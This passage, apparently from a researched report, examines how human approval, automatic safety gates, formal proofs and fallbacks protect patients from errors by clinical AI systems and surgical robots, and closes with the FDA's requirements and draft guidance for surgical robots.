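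These studies concern diagnoses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to approving an action before it executes. In a simulated intensive care ward, 38 doctors each saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined each patient, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and only then saw an AI recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. Each doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

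The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92%. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about eight of them at these rates, along with about 287 safe ones.

Some of those 287 would be legitimate disagreements. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that, given the same information, doctors' own first choices of fluid rate differed from the group average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. Disagreement this large among experts makes it hard to tell which stops are false.

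The 83% is probably optimistic for a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and each doctor had already chosen a dose. Choosing first gives a doctor something to compare the recommendation with, and designers could require it for high-consequence orders. However, the study didn't compare this with showing the recommendation immediately.

The experiment also tested whether doctors would keep rejecting an unsafe recommendation under pressure. A researcher playing the bedside nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one such recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had meant to stop. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones, in 70% of cases compared with 28%, so they need a senior colleague available.

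### Can explanations and warnings help?

An explanation can give the approver information to test, but people may not use it. Eye tracking showed that Festor's doctors looked more at the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe, but no more at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. By contrast, radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* were 12.2% more accurate with a model that set out its reasoning step by step than with no model. The format of an explanation matters, but so does how hard the output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI output is difficult to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

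Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a more direct aid in a randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

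The result is encouraging, but the researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make the same ones. The light could be green for a mistake that all the models tend to make. Warning doctors that a system is unreliable may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite such a warning.

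Evidence from everyday practice is less alarming but also less direct. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers concluded that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's output, but the comparison wasn't designed to show how doctors would respond to a wrong recommendation.

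### Overridden warnings

Hospitals have long used software that requires confirmation many times a day. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Overriding a useless warning is the right response, so these rates alone don't show that the check failed.

In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-Rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Potential or actual drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most of the warnings in this sample therefore took up clinicians' time for little benefit, but clinicians also dismissed a minority that mattered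 a great deal.

People respond less to prompts that repeat. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Workload alone had no clear effect, and clinicians did not gradually tire of a newly introduced alert. This suggests that removing repeated and irrelevant prompts would help more than telling staff to concentrate.

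Override rates for infusion pumps are harder to compare between hospitals, because each hospital sets its own soft limits and a narrow limit produces many unnecessary warnings. The pump's log is still useful within one hospital. If nurses override the same limit almost every time and patients come to no harm, the limit is probably too narrow. If they usually correct the rate after the warning, the limit is catching errors.

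### Taking back control from a robot

A surgeon who takes over from a robot has to notice the problem, understand it and continue the operation by hand. Published measurements of how long this takes in surgery are hard to find, so the best available figures come from driving simulators and test cars.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, less in urgent situations and more if they were holding a device such as a phone. But in *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

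Surgeons might be quicker than drivers because they watch a small area closely, or slower because anatomy is harder to interpret than a road. If surgeons typically took 2.7 seconds to respond, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s would travel 54 mm in that time, whereas the automatic gate in the earlier vessel example needed 2 mm plus the position error. For a surgeon to have three seconds' warning from 6 mm away, the instrument could move at no more than 2 mm/s.

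As automation takes over more of the work, clinicians may also become less able to detect the errors their supervision is meant to catch. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes this concern from intensive care, but notes that researchers have not tested it systematically over time.

A robot therefore needs something safe to do while the surgeon gets ready. Lee and colleagues' definition of level 4 autonomy goes further and requires the robot to be able to complete the procedure even if the surgeon does not respond to its call for help.

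### Approving once, approving each step, or supervising

| Design | What the person has to do | Time to decide | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan once | Judge the whole procedure from the scan and the plan | Minutes to hours | Anything that changes afterwards, such as a tracker that shifts |
| Approve each step | Judge whether the next step suits the present situation | Seconds, many times in one operation | A rare wrong step among many right ones |
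| Supervise with a stop button | Notice an unexpected danger while the robot is moving | Often a few seconds or less | Fast movements, and slow ones that look normal |

A single approval makes the best use of a surgeon's judgement, but it works much better for bone than for soft tissue. A stop button requires constant attention, leaves the least time to react, and may reassure patients more than it protects them. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, but a surgeon in the room can still be too slow to stop a sudden movement.

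Approving each step can become a reflex, even though it looks safest because the surgeon judges current information before anything happens. The clipping and cutting phase that SRT-H performed on pig gallbladders has 17 tasks. If one proposed step in 1,000 were wrong, the surgeon would see a wrong step about once in 59 operations, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed the key to continue out of a similar habit.

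Laboratory evidence supports the objection. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for particular objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Doctors could likewise miss a larger share of an AI system's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer, and the experiments on automation bias used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate.

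The usual response is to require approval only for the few steps that matter most. In the gallbladder example, the surgeon could confirm the identity of each tube before its first clip, then confirm the clips before each cut. This would reduce the number of approvals from 17 to four. Automatic gates would cover the other steps, including a check that later clips go on the same tube. Some evidence suggests that people attend to an interruption if it is forceful enough, as clinicians did with the near-hard stop for warfarin described earlier, but that alert also caused delays.

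Fewer approvals would reduce repetition, but wrong proposals would still be rare, and a surgeon could press "yes" to one without looking. The robot could first ask the surgeon to mark the duct on the screen, which requires finding it, then show its own choice and hold the action if the two differ. This is an independent double-check, with the robot acting as the second nurse. The method needs a trial in surgery, since marking takes time and the surgeon and the robot could both misread the same confusing anatomy.

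Choosing in advance which steps need approval can miss a normally harmless step that becomes dangerous in unusual anatomy. Robots can instead ask for help when their confidence is low. Cho and colleagues cite a version of the suturing robot STAR that adjusted its autonomy this way and reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control. But a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask for help, so the surgeon should still confirm the tubes in every operation.

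## How could anyone show that the check itself is reliable?

Because people tend to miss rare errors, much of the patient's protection has to come from automatic gates, which can also fail. A gate can miss a hazard, stop the robot unnecessarily, or stop it for a good reason but in a harmful way, such as halfway through sealing a blood vessel. Showing that a gate is reliable requires evidence about all three failures.

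### When unsafe commands are rare

Suppose a robot proposes 100,000 commands, of which 100 are unsafe. The gate catches 95% of the unsafe commands and wrongly stops 2% of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe commands | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 stops (4.5%) block unsafe commands. Safe commands outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe commands produces far more false stops than correct ones. A surgeon who sees 21 false stops for every correct one will probably start to override the gate.

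Catching more unsafe commands barely changes this. If the gate caught 99% of them, 4.7% of its stops would be correct. For half of its stops to be correct, the false-stop rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. This gate makes the right decision 98.0% of the time, but a gate that never stopped anything would be right 99.9% of the time. When errors are common, a gate can instead score well by stopping everything. Kim and Parker Jones designed a gate for brain-controlled robots that was right in 97% of trials with the weakest decoder. That decoder chose the wrong command so often that halting the robot every time would have been right in 73% of trials. A simpler gate that used only the decoder's confidence scored 74%. The full gate's 97% is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between missed hazards and false stops.

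A designer can make a larger share of the stops correct by applying the strict test only where unsafe commands are most common. Suppose 50 of the 100 unsafe commands are among the 1,000 commands the robot issues while its blade is near a vessel. If the same gate checked only those 1,000, it would catch about 48 of the unsafe commands and make 19 false stops, so about 71% of its stops would be correct. The other 50 unsafe commands would need a different protection, such as a speed limit.

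Another option is to run a slower, second test on the 2,093 commands that the first one stopped. With the same error rates, it would stop about 90 unsafe commands and 40 safe ones, so 69% of the final stops would be right. But the two tests together would miss 10 unsafe commands instead of five, and these figures hold only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If the first test only slows the instrument while the second one runs, instead of stopping it, its false alarms do little harm.

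The unit of a false-stop rate matters as much as the percentage. At the RAVEN II's rate of one command per millisecond, 100,000 commands take 100 seconds, and a 2% false-stop rate would mean about 20 false stops a second. These would probably come in bursts, because neighbouring commands are nearly identical. For drug orders, the same 2% would interrupt one safe order in 50. A manufacturer should report false stops per operation or per shift as well as per command.

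### How many trials does a claim need?

Suppose a gate fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n trials with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This rule gives the bounds quoted earlier for SafeGate's 100 blocked commands and Utah's 250 prescription renewals.

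| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

If the developers change the software in response to a failure, they have a new gate. The earlier trials count towards its reliability only if the developers can show that the change doesn't affect those trials' results.

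Only unsafe commands can show whether the check misses hazards, so the 30,000 trials for that claim must all be unsafe commands. In the example above, one command in 1,000 is unsafe, so the team would have to wait for 30 million commands. Testers insert faults deliberately to avoid the wait, but then the sample contains only the faults they thought of.

Commands from one operation, even 30,000 of them, are also not independent trials, because they share one patient and one registration. If the gate fails because of unusual anatomy, the relevant sample size is the number of patients. SRT-H succeeded on eight of eight pig gallbladders, which is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on its failure rate.

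Simulation makes it easy to run many tests, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulator. Only seven of the 220 studies in Shahid and colleagues' review compared the same surgical task in simulation and on a physical robot. Success rates on the physical robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Average positional errors differed by no more than 0.61 mm, so simulators may be better at predicting where an instrument will go than whether the task will succeed. These studies measured how well robots perform tasks rather than how well gates catch hazards, but a gate that depends on the same images and tissue models is likely to show the same gap between simulated and real performance.

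Simulation is much better for finding failures than for ruling them out, because one realistic failure is enough to disprove a claim, and testers can create situations that nobody would create in a patient. But a simulator that doesn't model bleeding provides no evidence about bleeding, however many times it is run. A sensible programme would use simulation to look for failures and to predict the results of a smaller set of physical trials. How far to trust the simulated results would then depend on how accurate those predictions were.

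### Proving that a tool stays inside its boundaries

Testing covers only a sample of the possible inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them, but only within a mathematical model of the system. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues applied formal proof to an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013). The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. The robot senses the surgeon's push and converts it into a velocity, while software enforces virtual fixtures, which in this case are flat boundaries that the surgeon defines before the operation.

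The robot's developers had tested an early version on a cadaver. It kept the tool inside the boundaries but slowed it in every direction near them, even when the surgeon was pulling away. They therefore wrote a new rule that reduces only the movement towards a boundary:

v₁ = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

Here v is the velocity that the surgeon's push would produce, d is the distance to the boundary, D is the thickness of a slow zone beside the boundary, and n is a unit vector pointing away from the boundary into the safe region. The rule removes none of the approach speed at the outer edge of the slow zone, half of it midway through, and all of it at the boundary.

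The team found two flaws when they tried to prove this rule safe. The software can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, so a fast tool could cross the whole slow zone before the next command. The team corrected this by predicting the tool's path during the delay. The redesigned rule was provably safe for one boundary but not for several.

The problem occurs where two boundaries meet at an acute angle. Suppose boundaries A and B meet at 60 degrees. The tool is touching B, and the surgeon pushes it at 10 mm/s towards the corner, parallel to A.

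1. The software checks A. The tool isn't approaching A, so the velocity stays the same.
2. The software checks B and removes the 8.7 mm/s directed at it.
3. The remaining 5 mm/s runs along B. Of this, 4.3 mm/s is now directed at A.
4. The software has already dealt with A, so the tool slides along B and out through the corner.

The designers had noticed an irregularity with acute angles but weren't sure whether it had any practical effect. Ordinary testing could easily have missed it, since a tester would have had to choose the right pair of boundaries and push in the right direction.

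In the final design, the software multiplies the whole velocity by one number between 0 and 1. Slowing the tool doesn't change its direction, so a correction for B can't create movement towards A. The price is that the tool tends to stick at a boundary instead of sliding along it. The team then proved this statement:

(tool on the safe side of every boundary) → [control program] (tool on the safe side of every boundary)

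The square brackets mean "at every moment of every possible run". If the tool starts in a safe place, it stays in one, no matter how the surgeon pushes or how many flat boundaries there are. The proof shows that each control cycle preserves safety. It has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop can check it in 70 minutes.

The proof covers the algorithm, not the finished program. It also assumes that the hardware circuit converting force into velocity is so fast and accurate that its imperfections don't matter, as *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, a companion article by Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), explains.

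The assumption about the patient is that the boundaries are in the right place. Work on related operations suggests how far off they could be. *CTA-based classification of occipital artery course variations at the atlanto-occipital interval* cites a mean registration error of 1.43 mm for a navigation system tested on deceased donors' skulls. *Enhancing Surgical Vision* gives 1.28 mm for a different system in a cadaver study, and notes that sinus surgeons accept errors of up to 1.5 to 2 mm. A tool proven never to cross its boundary could therefore still go a millimetre or two into the tissue that the boundary is meant to protect.

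A model can include moving anatomy. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* describes a controller for operating on a beating heart, with a proof that the tool stays within an allowable distance and orientation relative to the heart. According to the paper, such proofs are rare because surgical systems are too complex for most of the available methods.

### Checking a policy that a robot has learned

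Kouskoulas and colleagues checked a rule they could read, but software that learns by trial and reward contains only a network of numbers that turns measurements into movements, with no such rule to read. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a network in a simulator to expose a kidney tumour by grasping the fat over it and lifting the fat away. At each step, the network could move the instrument's tip by half a millimetre in any of three directions. During training, it lost points whenever the tip left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ.

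The team then checked the trained network against 11 limits on its movements:

1. They wrote each limit as a rule, for example that the network must not choose to move further left when the tip is within a certain range of positions.
2. For that whole range, they calculated the highest and lowest scores that the network could give to each possible movement.
3. If the forbidden movement's highest score was below the lowest score of a permitted one, the rule held everywhere in the range. If the forbidden movement always scored higher, the rule failed everywhere in it.
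4. If the scores overlapped, they split the range into smaller pieces and repeated the calculation.
5. They added up the pieces where the rule failed. Their share of the original range is the violation rate.

The average violation rate was 3.07%, compared with 27.02% for a network trained without the penalties. The two networks exposed the tumour about equally well. Nine of the eleven limits had no violations, one had 9.4%, and the limit on the side of the spinal column had 24.4%. The analysis therefore proves that the network obeys nine limits and breaks two, although Pore and colleagues write that it guarantees safety with high confidence.

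They also treat the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule. This is valid only if the robot doesn't spend disproportionate time in the bad regions. The robot rarely entered those regions in 1,000 simulated runs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the condition holds.

In another result, a network trained with only some of the penalties stayed within the limits those penalties covered, but everywhere in the range the team checked, it broke a limit they did not cover. Training against an incomplete list of hazards can push the robot towards an unlisted one.

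The work assumes that scans taken before the operation show where the patient's organs and tumour are. It leaves out contact with soft tissue near the target, even though pulling on fat will move whatever is attached to it. The map of failing regions may be more useful than the average, since a gate could stop the network from acting in those regions. The team plans to run its check during operation for this purpose.

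### Can a proof be wrong?

If the proof software works correctly, the conclusion follows from the model, but the model itself can still be wrong. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) warn in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* that modelling errors can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe. This could easily happen in differential dynamic logic, the method behind the skull-base proof, because a proof covers only the cases that meet the model's assumptions. If the model includes the condition "the surgeon's push is below 20 newtons", the proof doesn't examine what happens at 25. If nothing can satisfy a condition, the proof covers no cases at all, and any safety claim becomes provable.

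Proofs also need maintenance, since a hospital robot may stay in service longer than the tool that checked it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that earlier proofs about driving software had to be redone from scratch because the proof tool no longer had some of the functions they used.

A runtime monitor can check whether the assumptions hold during an operation. Ulbrich, Schreiter and colleagues divide verification into three phases in *A Concept for Multi-Phase Incremental Formal Verification in Robotic Guided Surgery*. Their example is a robot-held camera that must stay at least a distance s from certain points in the body, such as those on a blood vessel. During design, experts prove that the camera will always keep this distance if every new velocity passes a test. A velocity passes if the camera can move at it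 in a straight line until the next decision without coming within s of any of those points. Before the operation, software adds the patient's anatomy and checks the controller automatically, which should take minutes. During surgery, a monitor applies the same test after every decision.

This division of labour is good because the difficult mathematics is finished before the patient is anaesthetised. Ulbrich and colleagues tried it only on a simplified example. They note that the forbidden areas may move if the patient does, so the monitor also needs up-to-date positions.

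### When stopping is the dangerous choice

In the same design, a violation found during surgery can raise an alarm but cannot abort the operation. This limit is defensible because an automatic stop can itself injure the patient.

A fallback has to do less harm than the gate prevents. In the earlier calculation, the gate made 2,093 stops to prevent 95 unsafe actions. Suppose each of those 95 actions would have injured a patient, and that any injury caused by a stop is equally serious. The gate then injures more patients than it protects if more than 4.5% of its stops cause an injury. Most of those injuries would come from false stops, in operations that were going well.

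Sealing a vessel shows why one fallback can't serve for a whole task. The instrument grips the vessel, heats it until the walls fuse, and then cuts through the sealed part. The judgements in this table are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| When the gate stops the robot | Risky fallback | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jaws close | Few are risky if the path out is clear | Hold still or withdraw |
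| While the seal is forming | Open the jaws and withdraw, which may cause bleeding | Keep the jaws closed and call the surgeon, who decides whether to finish |
| After sealing, before the cut | Cut without checking the seal | Hold until the surgeon has inspected it |
| Partway through the cut | Withdraw the instrument | Stop the blade, keep the jaws closed and call the surgeon |

The reason for the stop matters too. If the camera has failed, the robot can't use it to withdraw safely. Kim and Parker Jones treat idling as the safe state for their assistive robot, which is reasonable for an empty gripper but less so for one holding a hot drink over someone's lap.

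A stop at the right moment counts as a success only if the fallback is also safe. Testers should therefore trigger a stop at every stage of the task and record what happens to the patient, or to the model or animal used in place of one. They should include stops when there is no real hazard, because those will be the most common kind.

### Putting the evidence into an argument

An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, such as test results, proofs and fallback trials.

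Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, built one at the University of York with a hospital doctor in Bradford. Their AI recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The team first mapped how doctors would use the recommendations, then looked for hazards in that workflow. They examined one hazard in detail, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose.

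Such a change can result from how these systems learn. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* explains that developers reward the software when a patient does well. This reward does not directly limit how much the dose can change between recommendations. The software also bases each decision only on the patient's current state. If that state leaves out the current dose, the software cannot tell a small adjustment from a large one.

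The York team built a requirement to control sudden dose changes into the model itself. One method they describe is changing the model's inputs to include safety-relevant information. They then evaluated the redesigned model to show that it met the requirement. Because the work was preparation for a trial in patients, the evaluation measures a change in the software's recommendations. They suggest first running the system silently on a ward, where staff would record its recommendations but not use them.

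The table simplifies the argument and adds the doubts that a reviewer might raise.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Analysis of the workflow | The detailed evidence covers only one hazard |
| Limiting sudden changes makes treatment safer | Clinical judgement | A patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a sudden increase |
| The redesigned model meets the requirement | Evaluation of its recommendations | Past records can't show how patients would have fared on different doses |
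| A doctor will reject a bad recommendation | The doctor chooses a dose before seeing the AI's | The doctor may still give way to the AI |

The second doubt matters most for a gate. A fixed limit on dose changes would produce a false stop just when a patient needed help quickly, so the limit has to allow for emergencies or let a doctor override it.

In a later project, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards for a different sepsis system, the AI Clinician. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, that system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. Every four hours, it sorts each patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose for that state. A claim that the system is safe in four hazards is stronger than a claim about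 only one, but someone still has to argue that the list is complete.

An assurance case shows a reviewer which claim each test supports and which claims have no test, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 would have been easier to challenge in this form, because reviewers would have seen that AECL gave no evidence for its claim that the computer would almost never select the wrong energy.

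### Faults that reach both the gate and the controller

Much of this reasoning assumes that the gate can still work when the controller goes wrong. Putting the gate on a separate computer protects it from a crash in the controller's software, but not from bad information that reaches both.

A smear on the camera lens that hides the edge of a vessel might cause 20 of the 100 unsafe commands. If the gate uses the same camera, it may miss all 20. It would also miss 5% of the other 80, or four commands, for a total of 24, so a gate that caught 95% of hazards in testing would catch 76% in use. Testers could easily have overlooked this because they leave the lens clean when they insert bad motor commands.

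Patient records create the same problem for drugs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that cannot be recorded electronically, such as those through the skin and breath. Because the record is incomplete, an AI system may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A gate that calculates the fluid balance from the same record would approve the recommendation.

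| Shared source | Error that could pass both | More independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Blood or a smear hides a vessel | A force sensor, or a second camera with its own lens |
| Registration | The whole map is shifted | An X-ray of the instrument in place |
| Patient record | A missing allergy or an incomplete fluid balance | Examining and asking the patient |
| Training data | Both models misread rare anatomy | Fixed rules, or a surgeon who marks the anatomy first |

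A check can be more or less independent of the system it checks. A second camera helps when the first has a smeared lens, but not when smoke fills the abdomen. A doctor sees the patient directly, but the AI's advice also affects what the doctor decides. In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but they still mean that a doctor's approval after seeing the advice isn't an independent judgment of whether it is right. The dose a doctor writes down before seeing the advice is much closer to an independent judgment.

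A team can test for shared faults by corrupting the source that the controller and the gate share, instead of the command. The team could cover part of the lens, shift the registration by three millimetres or delete an allergy from a test record. It would then count how often the controller proposes something unsafe and the gate allows it, because these joint failures are the ones that can harm the patient.

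## What does the FDA ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the device as a whole and has no general rule that a robot or AI system must check each action before executing it. The manufacturer has to show that the device is acceptably safe for its purpose, and may control a hazard with a gate, a safer tool, a warning or a restriction on who uses it. A few narrower requirements, mostly for devices that deliver drugs, amount to a gate or a fallback. For surgical robots, nearly everything specific that the FDA asks for is still a recommendation or a draft.

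In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, slides for a military health research meeting, Agler (2026), a deputy office director at the FDA, warned that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. Agler listed six possible mitigations for the risks of autonomy: human factors testing, bench testing, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. These are all ways to test a device, so they would not stop a wrong action in a particular patient unless the device being tested contains a gate.

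### Which demands are binding?

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) explains that "should" in FDA guidance means recommended but not required. A manufacturer may use another method if it can justify it. But a reviewer can ask for missing evidence and delay the decision, so companies have good reason to follow the guidance.

The FDA's binding requirements come from statutes and regulations. Its quality system regulation, which has incorporated an international standard since February 2026, requires manufacturers to manage risk while designing a device. If a manufacturer's own analysis relies on a gate to control a hazard, the manufacturer must verify that the gate works. This obligation depends on the manufacturer's choice of control, so another company could use training and a warning label for the same hazard, but it would have to persuade the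 FDA that these were enough.

The FDA also sets special controls, which are binding rules for one type of moderate-risk device. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces the ones for a surgical robot. Testing must show that the robot's interface supports safe use in every environment where it will be used, and the labelling must summarise the clinical tests, including adverse events. These two rules concern the people who operate the robot and do not limit its movements.

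Human factors tests are usually small. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If all 15 surgeons in a test avoided a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, by the formula used earlier for SRT-H. Fifteen people are enough to expose a confusing button, but not to show that surgeons will reliably reject a rare wrong proposal.

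The clearest binding rule about fallbacks applies to infusion pumps that take commands from a separate controller, such as insulin-dosing software. The manufacturer must ensure that treatment stays safe when the connection to the controller fails or comes back, and must test how the pump handles critical events while disconnected. The opioid pump described earlier also needs a fallback for when messages stop arriving. No comparable rule covers all surgical robots.

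The FDA can also press for a gate on a particular machine after an accident, as it did with the Therac-25.

### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what the manufacturer must show before selling the device. The table's last column adds what each route means for a gate.

| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer shows | Consequence for a gate |
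|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate-risk devices with a similar device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one | The comparison sets the standard, so a gap in the old device can persist in the new one |
| De Novo | New types of low-risk or moderate-risk device | General and special controls are enough to make the device acceptably safe and effective | The FDA can write a gate into the special controls, which then bind later devices of that type |
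| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device itself is safe and effective | The FDA can examine the gate as part of that particular design |

The FDA cleared the Senhance System, a surgical robot made by TransEnterix, through the 510(k) route. That route is efficient when a new robot differs little from an old one, but it gives manufacturers little reason to add checks before the robot acts. If the earlier robot had nothing to stop a surgeon from clipping the wrong duct, the FDA can still find a new robot with the same gap substantially equivalent.

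Adding autonomy can change a device's route to market. The FDA can't find two devices equivalent if the new technology raises different questions of safety, and Agler warns that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval if autonomy is added. But Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route, as the reference number on the slide shows. Maestro recognises the surgeon's instruments on camera and moves the camera by itself to follow them. The level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found, including one that mills bone, also reached the market through the two routes for moderate-risk devices.

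A company unsure of the route can ask the FDA before it submits anything for review. According to Agler's slides, the FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days, or five days before a scheduled meeting if that is sooner. It helps to ask at this stage whether a planned gate would satisfy reviewers, because adding a second position sensor to a finished robot could mean redesigning the arm.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

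In September 2026 the FDA published draft recommendations for robotically assisted surgical devices (RASDs). The first robotic operation in the US took place in 1992, but the draft appears to be the FDA device centre's first formal guidance on the subject, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) by Medmarc, which insures makers of medical products.

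The 50-page draft covers what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a robot. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists its main topics, and the first column below comes from that list. The other two columns explain why each topic matters for a gate and what a reviewer could ask. They are not the FDA's wording.

| Topic in the draft | Why it matters for a gate | A useful question for the manufacturer |
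|---|---|---|
| Stability and latency | Delay uses up the distance in which the instrument could have stopped | What is the longest delay, as well as the average? |
| Motion and position control | A gate that has the wrong position enforces the wrong boundary | How far can the reported tip be from the real one after hours of use? |
| Visualization | The surgeon and the software may depend on the same camera | What does the robot do when smoke or blood hides the tissue? |
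| Software | A fault can disable the check, as in the Therac-25 | Which state does the robot enter after each fault, and is that state safe at every step? |
| Wireless technology and cybersecurity | An intruder could alter a command after the gate has approved it | Does anything test the command that finally reaches the motors? |
| Clinical data | Success on a bench may not carry over to living tissue | How many false stops occurred per operation? |
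| Labelling and training | Staff need to know what the gate can't detect | Have users practised taking over after a stop? |

The second and fifth questions would have exposed two weaknesses of the RAVEN II: its reported position drifted slowly, and no hardware tested its final motor commands.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to change its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* that the groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations.

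The request for consistency is easy to support, because two sets of instructions for the same test waste effort without protecting anyone. A general limit on the cybersecurity requirements is harder to defend. A hospital might reasonably accept less documentation for a robot with no network connection, but a gate offers little protection if someone can alter commands after the gate has checked them. The questions about testing have no simple answer yet, because live animals are more realistic than simulators, but trying thousands of unsafe commands on them would be unethical. If the FDA accepts simulated evidence about a gate, it should also ask how well the simulator predicted the results of physical trials.

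### Robots outside the draft

The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. It also excludes robotic catheter systems that help place or use devices inside the body.

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes the usual parts of a surgical robot, including the console where the surgeon sits and the bedside cart that carries the arms. Medmarc reports that the draft treats operation as local if the console and cart are in the same operating room and as remote if they are not. This definition has no minimum distance, so a surgeon in the next room is operating remotely.

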